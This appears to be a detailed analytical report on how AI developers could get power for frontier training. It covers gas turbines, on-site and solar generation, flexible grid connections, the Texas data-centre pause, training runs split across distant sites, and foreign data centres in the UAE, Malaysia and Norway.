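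It is harder to tell whether there are enough generators. GE Vernova, one of the three largest makers of gas turbines, had orders for 83 GW at the end of 2025, with deliveries running into 2029. Epoch AI expects GE Vernova and Siemens together to produce more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030, but much of that will go abroad. American customers provided about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and about 20% of Siemens's. If American customers took 20–40% of the turbines, they would get 40–80 GW. Grid planners expect only about 80% of gas capacity to be available at peak demand, which would leave 32–64 GW from these two makers for all American uses, including ordinary power stations. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the output would go to AI, but argues that AI companies could buy orders from other customers and that manufacturers could expand further.

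Turbine orders are bought and sold, unlike positions in the grid queue. Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast in August that people were buying turbines to resell to data centres. An AI company can therefore get a turbine early, but the previous buyer may then have to wait longer.

Patel considers the large turbines less important than they seem. Asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast about Elon Musk's remark that the wait for one type of turbine blade went beyond 2030, he replied that companies could generate power in many other ways if they accepted some inefficiency. He said SemiAnalysis was tracking at least 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment, including makers of ship engines, and that data centres had ordered hundreds of gigawatts from them. Even at $3,500 per kW, more than twice the $1,500 used in the interview for a combined-cycle plant, the cost of running a GPU would rise by only a few cents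 an hour.

xAI's first data centre in Memphis is the clearest case of a company buying power for frontier training in time despite a limited grid connection. According to Works in Progress, the site could draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Ostrovsky reports that the company had a 140 MW data centre running within 122 days and later used the site to train Grok 4.

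Repeating this at a larger scale would be harder. xAI used an idle appliance factory, so it did not have to start from empty land. It rented generators and ran some of them before it had permits. A 4 GW run would need almost thirty times as much power, and the supply of rental generators is limited. On-site plants without a grid connection also need spare generators to cover breakdowns. Rabobank assumes 40–65% more capacity than the data centre uses, which is one reason the power costs more.

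Forecasters disagree about how far on-site generation will spread. Developers have announced more than 130 GW of power plants beside American data centres, but S&P Global Energy, cited by Rabobank, expects only 22–32 GW to be running by 2030, about a quarter of new data centre capacity. Patel expects around half of the capacity companies add at the end of the decade to have its own power. The forecasts may differ partly because Patel was describing the rate of additions near 2030, while S&P was forecasting the total by then. More than 20 GW of projects already have equipment, fuel and permits for their first phases, so the S&P range looks reachable, but this is weaker evidence that the full 130 GW will be built.

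Solar power with batteries could also avoid the grid. Epoch AI cites a proposal for off-grid sites of 100 MW to 1 GW, each with solar panels, batteries and a little gas for backup. Its proponents estimate that the American Southwest has room for more than 1,000 GW of such sites and that a large one would take about two years to build.

Providing solar power day and night is difficult. Epoch AI suggests dividing solar capacity by about five to estimate how much data centre capacity it can support. By that estimate, a 1 GW data centre would need around 5 GW of panels, covering about 150 square kilometres, or two and a half times the area of Manhattan. As of December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre that would run mainly on solar power. Rabobank doubts that solar and batteries can provide, without great expense, the 99.99% availability that large operators demand.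 Training could tolerate somewhat lower availability, because a run can stop and resume from a checkpoint, but leaving chips idle would cost far more than the electricity saved.

### Using the grid's spare hours

Flexible demand would let data centres connect to the existing grid sooner. A data centre that cuts its draw at peak times would need fewer new power plants and lines.

The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 study by Tyler Norris and colleagues. As Epoch AI reports it, the American grid could take about 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity, and 126 GW if they gave up 1%. Giving up 0.25% equals switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. The researchers expected partial cuts instead, spread over about 85 hours and averaging about a quarter of the site's draw.

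The lost computing would cost very little. Epoch AI values the output of a 1 GW site at $8.5 billion a year, so losing 0.25% of it would cost about $21 million. At Anthropic's highest revenue per megawatt, the loss would be $125 million, still far less than the value of connecting six months earlier. Even if all 22 hours fell within a 100-day frontier training run, the run would lose less than 1% of its computing time.

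There are several reasons to doubt the 76 GW estimate. It is a national total, and a region with spare power plants may still lack capacity on the lines and transformers that serve a particular site. Epoch AI thinks the estimate may be too optimistic, because nobody has tried flexible demand at close to 100 GW. Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be adjusting their demand if it were easy. Their normal pattern of use is also far from flexible. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the data centre company CloudHQ, puts their average draw at 80–90% of their peak, compared with 30–40% for homes.

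Grid operators must also be able to rely on the cuts. PJM proposed letting data centres avoid certain charges if they agreed to cut their demand first in an emergency, with compulsory cuts if too few volunteered. Data centre companies objected that this singled them out for worse service than existing customers, and utilities questioned PJM's authority to do it. Epoch AI thinks the dispute is mostly about that particular scheme. Google has separately agreed to cut its demand at peak times in Indiana and Tennessee.

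Power plants face a similar choice. They can often connect before the upgrades are finished if they agree to switch off when the lines are full, but Works in Progress reports that 87% of requests, measured by capacity, are for the slower, guaranteed service. In most regions, plants lose valuable payments if they choose flexible service. In Texas, where flexible connection is the default, projects get through the queue faster than anywhere else in the country. How readily data centres accept interruptions will probably also depend on what they get in return under the rules.

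Training is somewhat better suited to such an arrangement than serving. Cuts of about a quarter are well within what *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* assumes for training chips, but slightly more than it allows for inference chips. The Phoenix trial suggested that serving can be more flexible than this, but the trial was tiny compared with a gigawatt site. A company might therefore get a flexible connection sooner for a training campus than for a site handling live requests.

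This advantage has limits. Rabobank notes that the power draw of training clusters swings sharply, by megawatts at a time, which is hard for a grid to handle even when the average is low. Serving sites can also take part without slowing down if batteries or generators power them during the cuts. Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that enough batteries and rarely used power plants could free about 20% of the American grid, or some 200 GW, for data centres, though he conceded that the regulatory side would not be easy. With such backup, neither training nor serving has to stop, so the difference between them matters much less.

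### Permits, neighbours and the Texas pause

Gas generators need air permits because they emit nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease. Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers for TIME magazine that found nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in nearby Memphis neighbourhoods after xAI installed its turbines. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls. Companies can buy those controls, or fuel cells, which Rabobank describes as quieter and cleaner and therefore easier to permit, but this spending cannot guarantee approval by a certain date.

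Labour is also short, though money can do more to relieve this shortage. The 1.2 GW Abilene site employed about 5,000 people at its peak, and Patel's host calculated that 100 GW would take around 400,000 at the same rate. The United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel called labour a very large constraint but expected higher pay, foreign workers and factory-built sections of data centres to overcome it.

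Opposition often concerns electricity bills, which companies can partly address with money. Bertolacini and colleagues count 25 utilities in 19 states with special tariffs for data centres. Many require minimum payments and collateral, so that other customers don't have to pay for power plants and lines that a data centre orders and never uses. The researchers modelled a 100 MW site in Virginia and found it would bring in $37 million more than it cost to serve over the life of the assets. Different assumptions about power plants gave results from a $166 million benefit to a $92 million cost. The tariffs reduce the risk to households without removing it, and they don't address noise or water use.

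In March 2026, Patel recommended Texas as a place where developers could avoid much of the red tape. On 3 August the state's governor, Greg Abbott, ordered regulators to audit data centres seeking a grid connection and to let none connect until the audit was finished. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that developers must disclose their financing, ownership, expected power and water use, and plans to limit the effects on their neighbours. Large users had asked the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the main Texas grid, for 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026) puts the state's record demand, set on 22 July, at 91 GW. Most of the requested capacity will surely never be built, so the audit is partly meant to find out which projects are real.

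ERCOT postponed "Batch Zero", its first study of large connection requests as a group. To take part, most developers had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a 1 GW site, that is $50 million, less than 1% of one year's costs, but it did not exempt anyone from the delay.

National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advises that the order may not apply to sites that rely purely on their own generators and do not connect through ERCOT, or to sites in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's area. A developer relying on this legal reading would be taking some risk. The order makes no distinction by size or purpose, so a company could not avoid it by dividing its serving capacity among small sites, and a training campus gets no special treatment.

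Regulators gave more detail in mid-August. ABC13's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* reports that ERCOT had already planned to check large projects, and that the order added requirements and moved the checks ahead of the connection study. The Washington Examiner's *Abbott's data center construction pause will take 'several months'* reports that regulators expected the audit to take "several months". It covers up to 300 of the more than 1,800 projects that were seeking connections, or at most about a sixth.

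Cobler (2026), in *Data center audit lacks specifics*, reported that observers of Texas policy questioned how much the vaguely defined audit would restrain growth. Within weeks of the order, Abbott announced that several big companies would comply with his standards, according to Texas Standard's *Gov. Abbott has ordered a pause on data center approvals*. This early industry support suggests that large developers expect to pass the audit, and they may benefit if it removes speculative projects from the queue.

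It is unclear whether the pause has ended. *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals* (Furman, Zavodnick and Brum, 9 November 2026) still opened its discussion of grid delays with Abbott's order. A wait of several months would be consistent with Epoch AI's forecast, but developers and their lenders had no end date to plan around. Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August that such state restrictions would reduce the supply of computing and raise its price. The restrictions also give developers another reason to generate their own power, which lengthens the wait for small turbines and engines and means more projects need air permits.

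## Splitting one training run across several sites

A developer that can't get 5 or 10 GW in one place may still get a few hundred megawatts in each of many places. If it can join those sites into one cluster, the largest available site no longer limits the size of the largest run. Rollouts and experiments can already be split across sites fairly easily, so the dispute is mainly about pretraining, in which the chips exchange data constantly.

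### Data parallelism

Engineers usually divide a large run among its chips in several ways at once. Tensor parallelism splits the individual multiplications inside each layer of the model, and pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips. Data parallelism gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model and a different part of the data.

These methods need very different amounts of communication. Engineers keep the heaviest traffic on the fastest links, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues explain in *Agora* (2026), so tensor parallelism stays within a server or rack. In a GB300 rack, according to a technical post by Nvidia, each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with its neighbours but only 0.1 terabytes a second with machines outside. Data parallelism needs just one exchange per batch, which makes it the natural way to divide a run between distant sites. It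 works as follows:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Software divides the next batch of data among the sites in proportion to their computing capacity.
3. Each site processes its share and computes a gradient, a list showing how to change each of the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce its errors.
4. The sites exchange gradients and combine them.
5. Every site applies the same combined update, so the copies are identical again when the next batch begins.

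Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one site had processed the whole batch. But no site can start the next batch until the exchange is complete, so the method is practical only if the exchange takes much less time than the computing.

### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

Epoch AI's study of decentralised training, published in October 2025, tests this with a hypothetical 10 GW training run. It places 23 data centres beside existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. One plant, Rock Springs in Maryland, generates just 2% of what it could in a year because it runs only when local demand peaks. Epoch AI doubts that these plants could provide that much spare capacity and uses them as a rough guide to where developers might find power.

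A 4,800 km ring of fibre-optic cable joins the sites. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active at a time, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read). Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew, has 2 trillion parameters.

Epoch AI assumes a batch of 1.1 billion tokens. Larger batches would give a more accurate gradient, but beyond about this size the improvement is too small to justify the extra computing. The run therefore takes about 1.8 million updates, and to finish in 100 days it needs

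time per batch = 8.64 million seconds ÷ 1.8 million updates = about 4.8 seconds

The exchange has two parts. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km of fibre, and the gradients take longer than that to send, because each of the 72 trillion parameters needs 16 bits. With links of 6 petabits (6,000 trillion bits) a second,

exchange time = 0.024 + (72 trillion × 16 ÷ 6,000 trillion) = about 0.22 seconds

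This meets Epoch AI's target of 250 milliseconds, which is 5% of the time each batch takes. Even if the chips sat idle during the exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

A link of 6 petabits a second has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but the fibre is fairly cheap. Burying it costs about $53,000 per kilometre, and the fibre and its casing add $6,700 per kilometre, for a total of $290 million. Switches at the 23 sites add $120 million, bringing the whole network to $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion the buildings would cost.

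That figure is probably too low, because Epoch AI's breakdown has no entry for optical transceivers, the devices that send and receive light at each end of a link. At 800 gigabits a second per channel, the ring would need about 345,000 of them. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, they would add $3.5 billion. The network would then cost about 4% as much as the buildings, or less than 2% as much as the buildings and chips together, so Epoch AI's conclusion would still hold.

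### What the result depends on

Batch size matters most. Epoch AI extrapolates its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from published research on much smaller runs. This is about 17 times the largest batch used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. The same research suggests the best batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. Scaling DeepSeek's batch by that rule gives about 730 million tokens.

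The table shows how the longest possible delay changes if the links stay the same and computing never overlaps with the exchange.

| Version of the design | Time per batch | Exchange time | Delay to a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 4.8 s | 0.22 s | 5 days |
| Batch of 730 million tokens | 3.2 s | 0.22 s | 7 days |
| Twice as many parameters, but no more of them active | 4.8 s | 0.41 s | 9 days |
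| Batch of 63 million tokens, as in DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 s | 0.22 s | 79 days |

In the last case, the light's travel time alone is 9% of the time per batch, so faster links could not bring the delay down to 5%, and a developer would have to choose sites closer together. The design is much less sensitive to moderate errors in the batch size.

A larger model is easier to accommodate, since adding bandwidth is cheap once the trench is dug. At Epoch AI's prices, doubling the capacity of every link would cost about $150 million, mostly for switches. The hypothetical model also produces a lot of traffic for the computation it requires, because traffic depends on all 72 trillion parameters, while computation depends mainly on the 4 trillion active ones. A conventional model with 4 trillion parameters, all active, would take about the same computation per token and produce one eighteenth of the traffic.

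Overlapping communication with computation would reduce the delay. A site computes the gradient for the model's last layer first, so it can start sending that part while it works on the earlier layers. Epoch AI's estimate leaves this out, so its figure of five days is pessimistic if its other assumptions are right.

### Exchanging updates less often

Developers can also let each site train alone for a while between exchanges. The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google researchers introduced in 2023. Each site starts from the same parameters and takes a number of ordinary training steps on its own data. The sites then compare where they have ended up:

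combined change = average over the sites of (parameters at the last exchange − site's parameters now)

A second rule, the outer optimiser, uses this combined change to update the shared model. It carries over part of the previous updates as momentum, which the researchers found works much better than simply averaging the sites' parameters. Every site then resumes training from the updated model.

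Data parallelism with an exchange at every step performs the same calculation as training at one site, but exchanging less often changes the calculation and can produce a worse model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original researchers took up to 500 steps between exchanges, cutting communication 500-fold with only a small loss in performance. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of a small language model trained on two machines rose from 34.13 with an exchange at every step to 35.35 with one every 128 steps and 36.37 with one every 512. On four machines, however, exchanging every 128 steps gave a slightly better result than exchanging at every step, so differences this small may be partly chance.

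The loss also tends to grow with the number of sites. Epoch AI calculates from published experiments that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training computation by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 23 sites gives a factor of about 1.8. A company that can afford dedicated fibre would do far better to exchange gradients at every step and accept a delay of a few days.

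Some evidence suggests that the penalty shrinks in larger models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a study of the governance of such methods, cites experiments in which DiLoCo became more effective as models grew and in some settings outperformed ordinary data parallelism. If that trend continues at frontier scale, the factor of 1.8 is far too pessimistic, but the published tests use much smaller models.

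Later versions mainly change the timing of the exchange. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and exchanges them one at a time while training continues, which avoids a burst of traffic. But every site still has to keep pace with the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Google, removes that requirement. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own speed, so a learner that fails or falls behind doesn't stop the rest. A central program collects fragments from the learners that are ready, waits briefly for others, and gives more weight to learners that have processed more data.

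The team estimated the bandwidth needed to train a model with 5 billion parameters across eight data centres, assuming one-second training steps and chips computing 95% of the time. Ordinary data parallelism needed 198 gigabits a second, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3. Compressing the updates from 16 bits per value to 4 reduced Decoupled DiLoCo's requirement to 0.84 gigabits a second.

The largest model tested for quality with eight learners had 9 billion parameters. It averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, against 67.8 for the same model trained conventionally, and 55.3 on image benchmarks, against 56.2. Results were slightly worse with 16 learners, at least for a model of 2 billion parameters, though the researchers expect larger models and more data to help. These results are encouraging for splitting a run among a few large sites, but they give weaker support for splitting it among 23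 sites.

Google also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Douillard (2026) says in the company's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. The comparison favours the new method because the researchers gave the conventional run no extra bandwidth. Douillard, Rush and colleagues themselves call the comparison somewhat contrived, since a company planning a large run would arrange suitable links in advance. The run does show that a company could use sites that have power but no special fibre.

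The same team tested learners that join only when chips are free. In a simulation with twice as many learners available for part of the run, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 75% of the usual time, while ordinary data parallelism was no faster. A data centre that has power only at some hours could contribute to a run this way.

Researchers outside the large companies have tested low-communication methods on bigger models. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe training a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Participants took 30 training steps between exchanges. They sent only the largest changes, in compressed form, which made each message 146 times smaller. Together, the two measures reduced traffic more than 4,000-fold.

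The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, against 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with 80.6% against 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues note that the models had different data and training recipes, and LLaMA-2 was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. The comparison therefore shows that the method can produce a competent model of this size, but not how much the infrequent exchanges reduced its quality.

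*DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a similar system for models with more than 100 billion parameters. That is still far fewer than Llama 4 Behemoth's 2 trillion, so frontier developers would be taking a risk by relying on such methods for their most expensive run.

### Reinforcement learning across sites

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because the sites that generate rollouts don't need to communicate with one another. Each receives a copy of the model, works through its own tasks and returns the rollouts, which are far smaller than a set of gradients. The main burden is sending out new versions of the model. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would take 40 seconds to send over a link of 400 gigabits a second. The sites can keep working while an update arrives, because rollouts can come from a slightly out-of-date model. According to Epoch AI, that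 model is often two to five versions old.

Generating rollouts also takes up most of the chips' time. A model writes rollouts one token at a time, and its speed is limited by the chips' memory speed. In INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run Epoch AI knew of in December 2025, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate rollouts for a model with 32 billion parameters. These machines performed four times as much computation as those that updated the model. If a 10 GW run divided its power in the same ratio, only about 2 GW would need to be at the central trainer, and the other 8 GW could be wherever power was available.

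The ratio will vary between runs. Prime Intellect discarded groups of attempts that contained nothing to learn from, which raised the share of work spent on generation. The company specialises in decentralised training, but it trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, at a central site. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, cautioned in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that reinforcement learning is less well understood than pretraining.

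### Multi-site runs so far

Google and OpenAI have trained major models on more than one cluster. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said Google trained the first Gemini model at several sites, with several clusters at each. Google put a copy of the model on each group of 4,096 chips and used data parallelism between the groups, synchronizing them at every training step. OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters to train GPT-4.5.

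The distances in both cases are apparently not public, but they matter a great deal for electricity. Two buildings a kilometre apart may depend on the same substation and transmission lines, in which case splitting a run between them does little to relieve a local shortage. SemiAnalysis reports that Google has two main groups of AI data centres, one in Ohio and one around Iowa and Nebraska, with large sites close together in each. Based on the model's likely size and the chips Google used, Epoch AI suspects that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four nearby buildings drawing a total of 20 to 200 MW.

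Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, also joins several buildings. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* puts its planned power at about 1 GW and reports that Meta has already used the first stage for training. One network layer connects the machines within each building, and another connects the buildings over longer distances. The project shows that companies can run this kind of network in production, but all of the cluster's power still has to reach one area.

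The public evidence on training runs split between distant regions consists mostly of tests. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart in May 2025. Light would take about 5 milliseconds to cross that distance. The model was far larger than the one in Google's 12-billion-parameter run, but the test used only two sites.

Microsoft has gone furthest in preparing for such runs. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are about 1,000 km apart in a straight line, and it is building a network to train models across distant regions. Microsoft gives the network's capacity as up to 400 terabits a second. If all of that were available between two sites, they could exchange the gradients of a model with 2 trillion parameters in about a tenth of a second. Exchanging the gradients of Epoch AI's hypothetical model would take almost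 3 seconds, which is too long for a 4.8-second batch unless most of the exchange overlapped with computing. The network therefore looks adequate for models of recent size, but the 10 GW design would need about 15 times its capacity.

Equipment makers expect more companies to follow. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports on a talk at the Supercomputing 2026 conference about "scale-across" networks, which join machines in different buildings or regions. Google has introduced one, called Virgo, for work that exceeds the space and power of a single data centre, and Cisco and Marvell are developing routers, chips and optical links for such networks. This investment suggests that large customers want to spread their work across sites, though the networks also help with moving data and serving models.

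### Company sites and volunteers' computers

"Decentralised training" can also mean pooling many people's computers over the internet, which is a much harder engineering problem than joining a few large sites with private fibre. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, one hundred-millionth of the capacity of a link in Epoch AI's design. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 by ordinary data parallelism at that speed would take 5,000 years.

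Avraham and colleagues show that better methods can reduce the problem. Their system, Agora, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The 330 contributing machines were mostly consumer GPUs, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. Each machine held one of the model's seven stages, and the system compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. For each unit of computing power, Agora processed 63% as many tokens as a central cluster of H100 chips. A company short of chips and electricity would find that loss hard to accept.

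Covenant-72B falls between the two kinds. Anyone could join the training run, but each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data centre GPUs. The run took about 5 × 10²³ operations, around a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with about 5-fold for frontier training. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but finding enough computers would be difficult. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train the GPT-4 generation of models. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) cites measurements showing that, for runs on rented cloud machines, charges for moving data between regions can exceed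 the cost of the machines.

Epoch AI doesn't expect frontier companies to train over the internet, since they can afford more efficient data centres. For these companies, the volunteer runs are mainly useful as tests of methods they could use between their own sites.

### Why companies still prefer one campus

Long links give a run more ways to fail. In a synchronous run, every site must finish its part before any can continue, so one broken link or slow site can leave all the others idle. Tom's Hardware also mentions congestion and lost data, which reduce a link's useful speed. Private fibre avoids congestion from other users, and Epoch AI calculates that resending lost data would add only about a millisecond to each exchange. Cable breaks and faults at a site would be more serious.

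But runs of this size would fail often even on one campus. Avraham and colleagues report that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, a run on 3.7 million GPUs would be interrupted about every 50 seconds. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a cluster with failures about that often. A single group of chips that could remove failed machines and continue did useful work 69% of the time, compared with 94% for eight separate learners. A developer could also use separate learners on one campus, so this result doesn't favor spreading the chips across sites. It suggests that developers training at this scale will need some of the same software whether the chips are on one campus or several.

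Even with that software, coordinating many sites takes scarce engineering time. Each site needs its own permits, workers and materials, and fibre that crosses several states needs approval along the route. A company that is short of power because local approvals are slow may not want to seek approvals for 23 sites. Companies can avoid some of this by buying capacity from firms that already own fibre routes. According to Transformer, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said Microsoft signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. That is about 24 times Epoch AI's estimate for the whole 10 GW network, although Microsoft will use the fibre for more than training.

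Transformer argues that companies' continued pursuit of giant campuses suggests that splitting a run makes training substantially less efficient. The developer Crusoe, for example, is building a 1.8 GW site in Wyoming that it has designed to expand to 10 GW. But companies would have reason to prefer a campus even if splitting wasted very little computing time, because a campus suits every training method, including those unsuited to distant sites and future ones that might need more communication. Most companies also haven't had to choose yet, because the largest sites can still hold a frontier run.

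Utilities may push AI companies towards smaller sites. If one went bankrupt, a utility that had built lines and plants for its 5 GW campus would struggle to find another customer of that size, but could more easily replace a 300 MW customer. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt where they can, and to split clusters larger than 10 GW among sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

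If one training run could be split across several sites, medium-sized sites would be as useful for training as for serving, but developers would still have to find the full 10 GW. The 23 sites in Epoch AI's design average 435 MW, nearly three times the power of Grok 3's cluster, and each would need its own generators or grid connection. A run could begin at the first sites to get power and add the others later, so a delay at one site would slow the run without stopping it.

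## Moving data centres abroad

A developer that can't get enough power in the United States, at one site or many, can look for it abroad. In 2024, IFP compared forecasts that AI data centres worldwide could need more than 130 GW of new power by 2030 with forecasts that American generation would grow by only 30 GW. On those trends, it expected companies to have to build most new AI capacity abroad. It thought most training might have to move too, even if American policymakers reserved most of the country's AI power for it.

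So far the largest AI data centres have stayed in the United States. At the end of November 2026, the five largest that Epoch AI knew of were all there, led by Colossus 2, whose estimated capacity had risen to 1,246 MW. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, also says the United States dominates the buildout.

The main attraction of building abroad is speed. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) explains that state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) plan power plants, transmission lines and much of the demand together, while an American developer may wait years behind other projects.

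Price is a weaker reason to move. According to The Next Web, industrial power in the Gulf cost about $110 per MWh before this year's war with Iran, well below prices in parts of Europe but above the $83 that Epoch AI uses for American data centres. At a constant 1 GW, power in the Gulf would cost about $0.23 billion a year more than in America. That is less than 3% of the yearly cost of such a site, so a company that gained even a few months by building there would more than recover the extra cost. However, it would depend on export licences for its chips, face a higher risk of theft or attack, and often find fewer skilled workers.

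### Three foreign sites

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (May 2025) announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi with a 1 GW first phase. The Emirati AI company G42 is building that phase, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE are running slightly late. In June 2026, Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* expected the first phase in the third quarter. On 23 November, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* showed no operating capacity and projected 200 MW for December and 1 GW for January 2028. These dates are uncertain because Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old, so it judged progress partly from a similar building in Ajman that was more than a year late. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that the first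 200 MW are almost finished. According to Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE*, G42 had confirmed no dates for the rest of the gigawatt or the wider campus.

Workers began clearing the land in June 2025, so construction would take 18 months if the first 200 MW open in December 2026. The largest American sites also take less than two years. The UAE's planning system may still allow the later gigawatts to be built faster than in America, but the schedule for the first 200 MW is not evidence of this.

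The UAE also has to build most of the power it is offering. The country used about 173 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, of which data centres used 3. A constant 1 GW load would use almost 9 TWh a year, and the full campus would add a quarter to national consumption. The National describes two large projects under way. One combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock from 2027, which fits Epoch AI's rule of dividing solar capacity by five. The other is a 1 GW gas plant specifically for data centres. Together they could supply the first phase and its cooling, but not the whole campus.

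A much larger foreign site is already running in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when they were using 7% of its electricity, and Fortune (2025) reports that many developers chose Malaysia for its cheap land and abundant energy. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that the Johor campus grew from 50 MW of computing equipment at the end of 2024 to 240 MW in January 2026 and 473 MW in October. With cooling, it probably needs 570 to 710 MW, enough for a frontier training run of the size EPRI's forecast implies for late 2026.

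There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model at the site, and Epoch AI does not know who owns its chips. BeBeez reports that DayOne, the operator, has worked with Oracle to serve ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* (2025) says that Chinese technology companies came to Malaysia to reach customers across South-East Asia. Johor shows that a power shortage can move data centres across a border, but these moved next door, where they could still serve Singapore.

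The Nordic example is smaller, a 42 MW site in southern Norway where the cloud company CoreWeave has about 20,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data. The site has probably been running since July 2025. The entry lists OpenAI as a user but marks this as speculative. Plans in the region are much larger. For example, DayOne wants to build a 560 MW campus near Helsinki, according to Baxtel's *DayOne Targets 560MW Data Center Campus Outside Helsinki, Finland*.

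| Site | Running in late November 2026 | Planned | Power source | Training or serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 0 MW | 200 MW in December 2026, 1 GW in January 2028 | Gas, nuclear and solar | Mostly serving, judging by its backers' statements |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Johor | 473 MW | No further growth projected | Not stated | Unknown |
| CoreWeave Norway | 42 MW | No further growth projected | Not stated, though Norway's grid is mostly hydroelectric | Unknown |

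The three sites have 515 MW running in total, about 3% of the 15.7 GW in Epoch AI's database. The true foreign share of AI computing is certainly higher, because the database includes other foreign sites and, by Epoch AI's estimate, covered only 44% of the world's AI computing in September. But the three sites have so far supplied at most 42 MW to American frontier developers, the companies IFP had in mind, and even that figure depends on the guess about OpenAI.

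Google and SpaceX have proposed data centres in orbit, where some paths give solar panels almost constant sunlight and operators need not wait for a grid connection. Cooling is a serious difficulty because heat can leave only as radiation in a vacuum. A two-sided radiator at 60°C sheds roughly 1.2 kW per square metre, so 1 GW would need about 0.8 square kilometres of radiators as well as several square kilometres of panels. Operators would also have to launch the chips and could not easily repair them. Orbital data centres will therefore not relieve a power shortage in the next few years.

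### Export licences for chips

American companies need a government licence to send advanced AI chips to many countries, including the UAE. The terms can change much faster than companies can build data centres. Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026* reports that a rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have allowed the UAE a quarter to a third of the computing power in the deal that the Trump administration was negotiating in May 2025.

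That preliminary deal allowed the UAE 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with 100,000 for G42 and the rest for American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. The analysts TrendForce estimate that a server with 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws about 140 kW, so

100,000 chips ÷ 72 chips per server × 140 kW = about 194 MW

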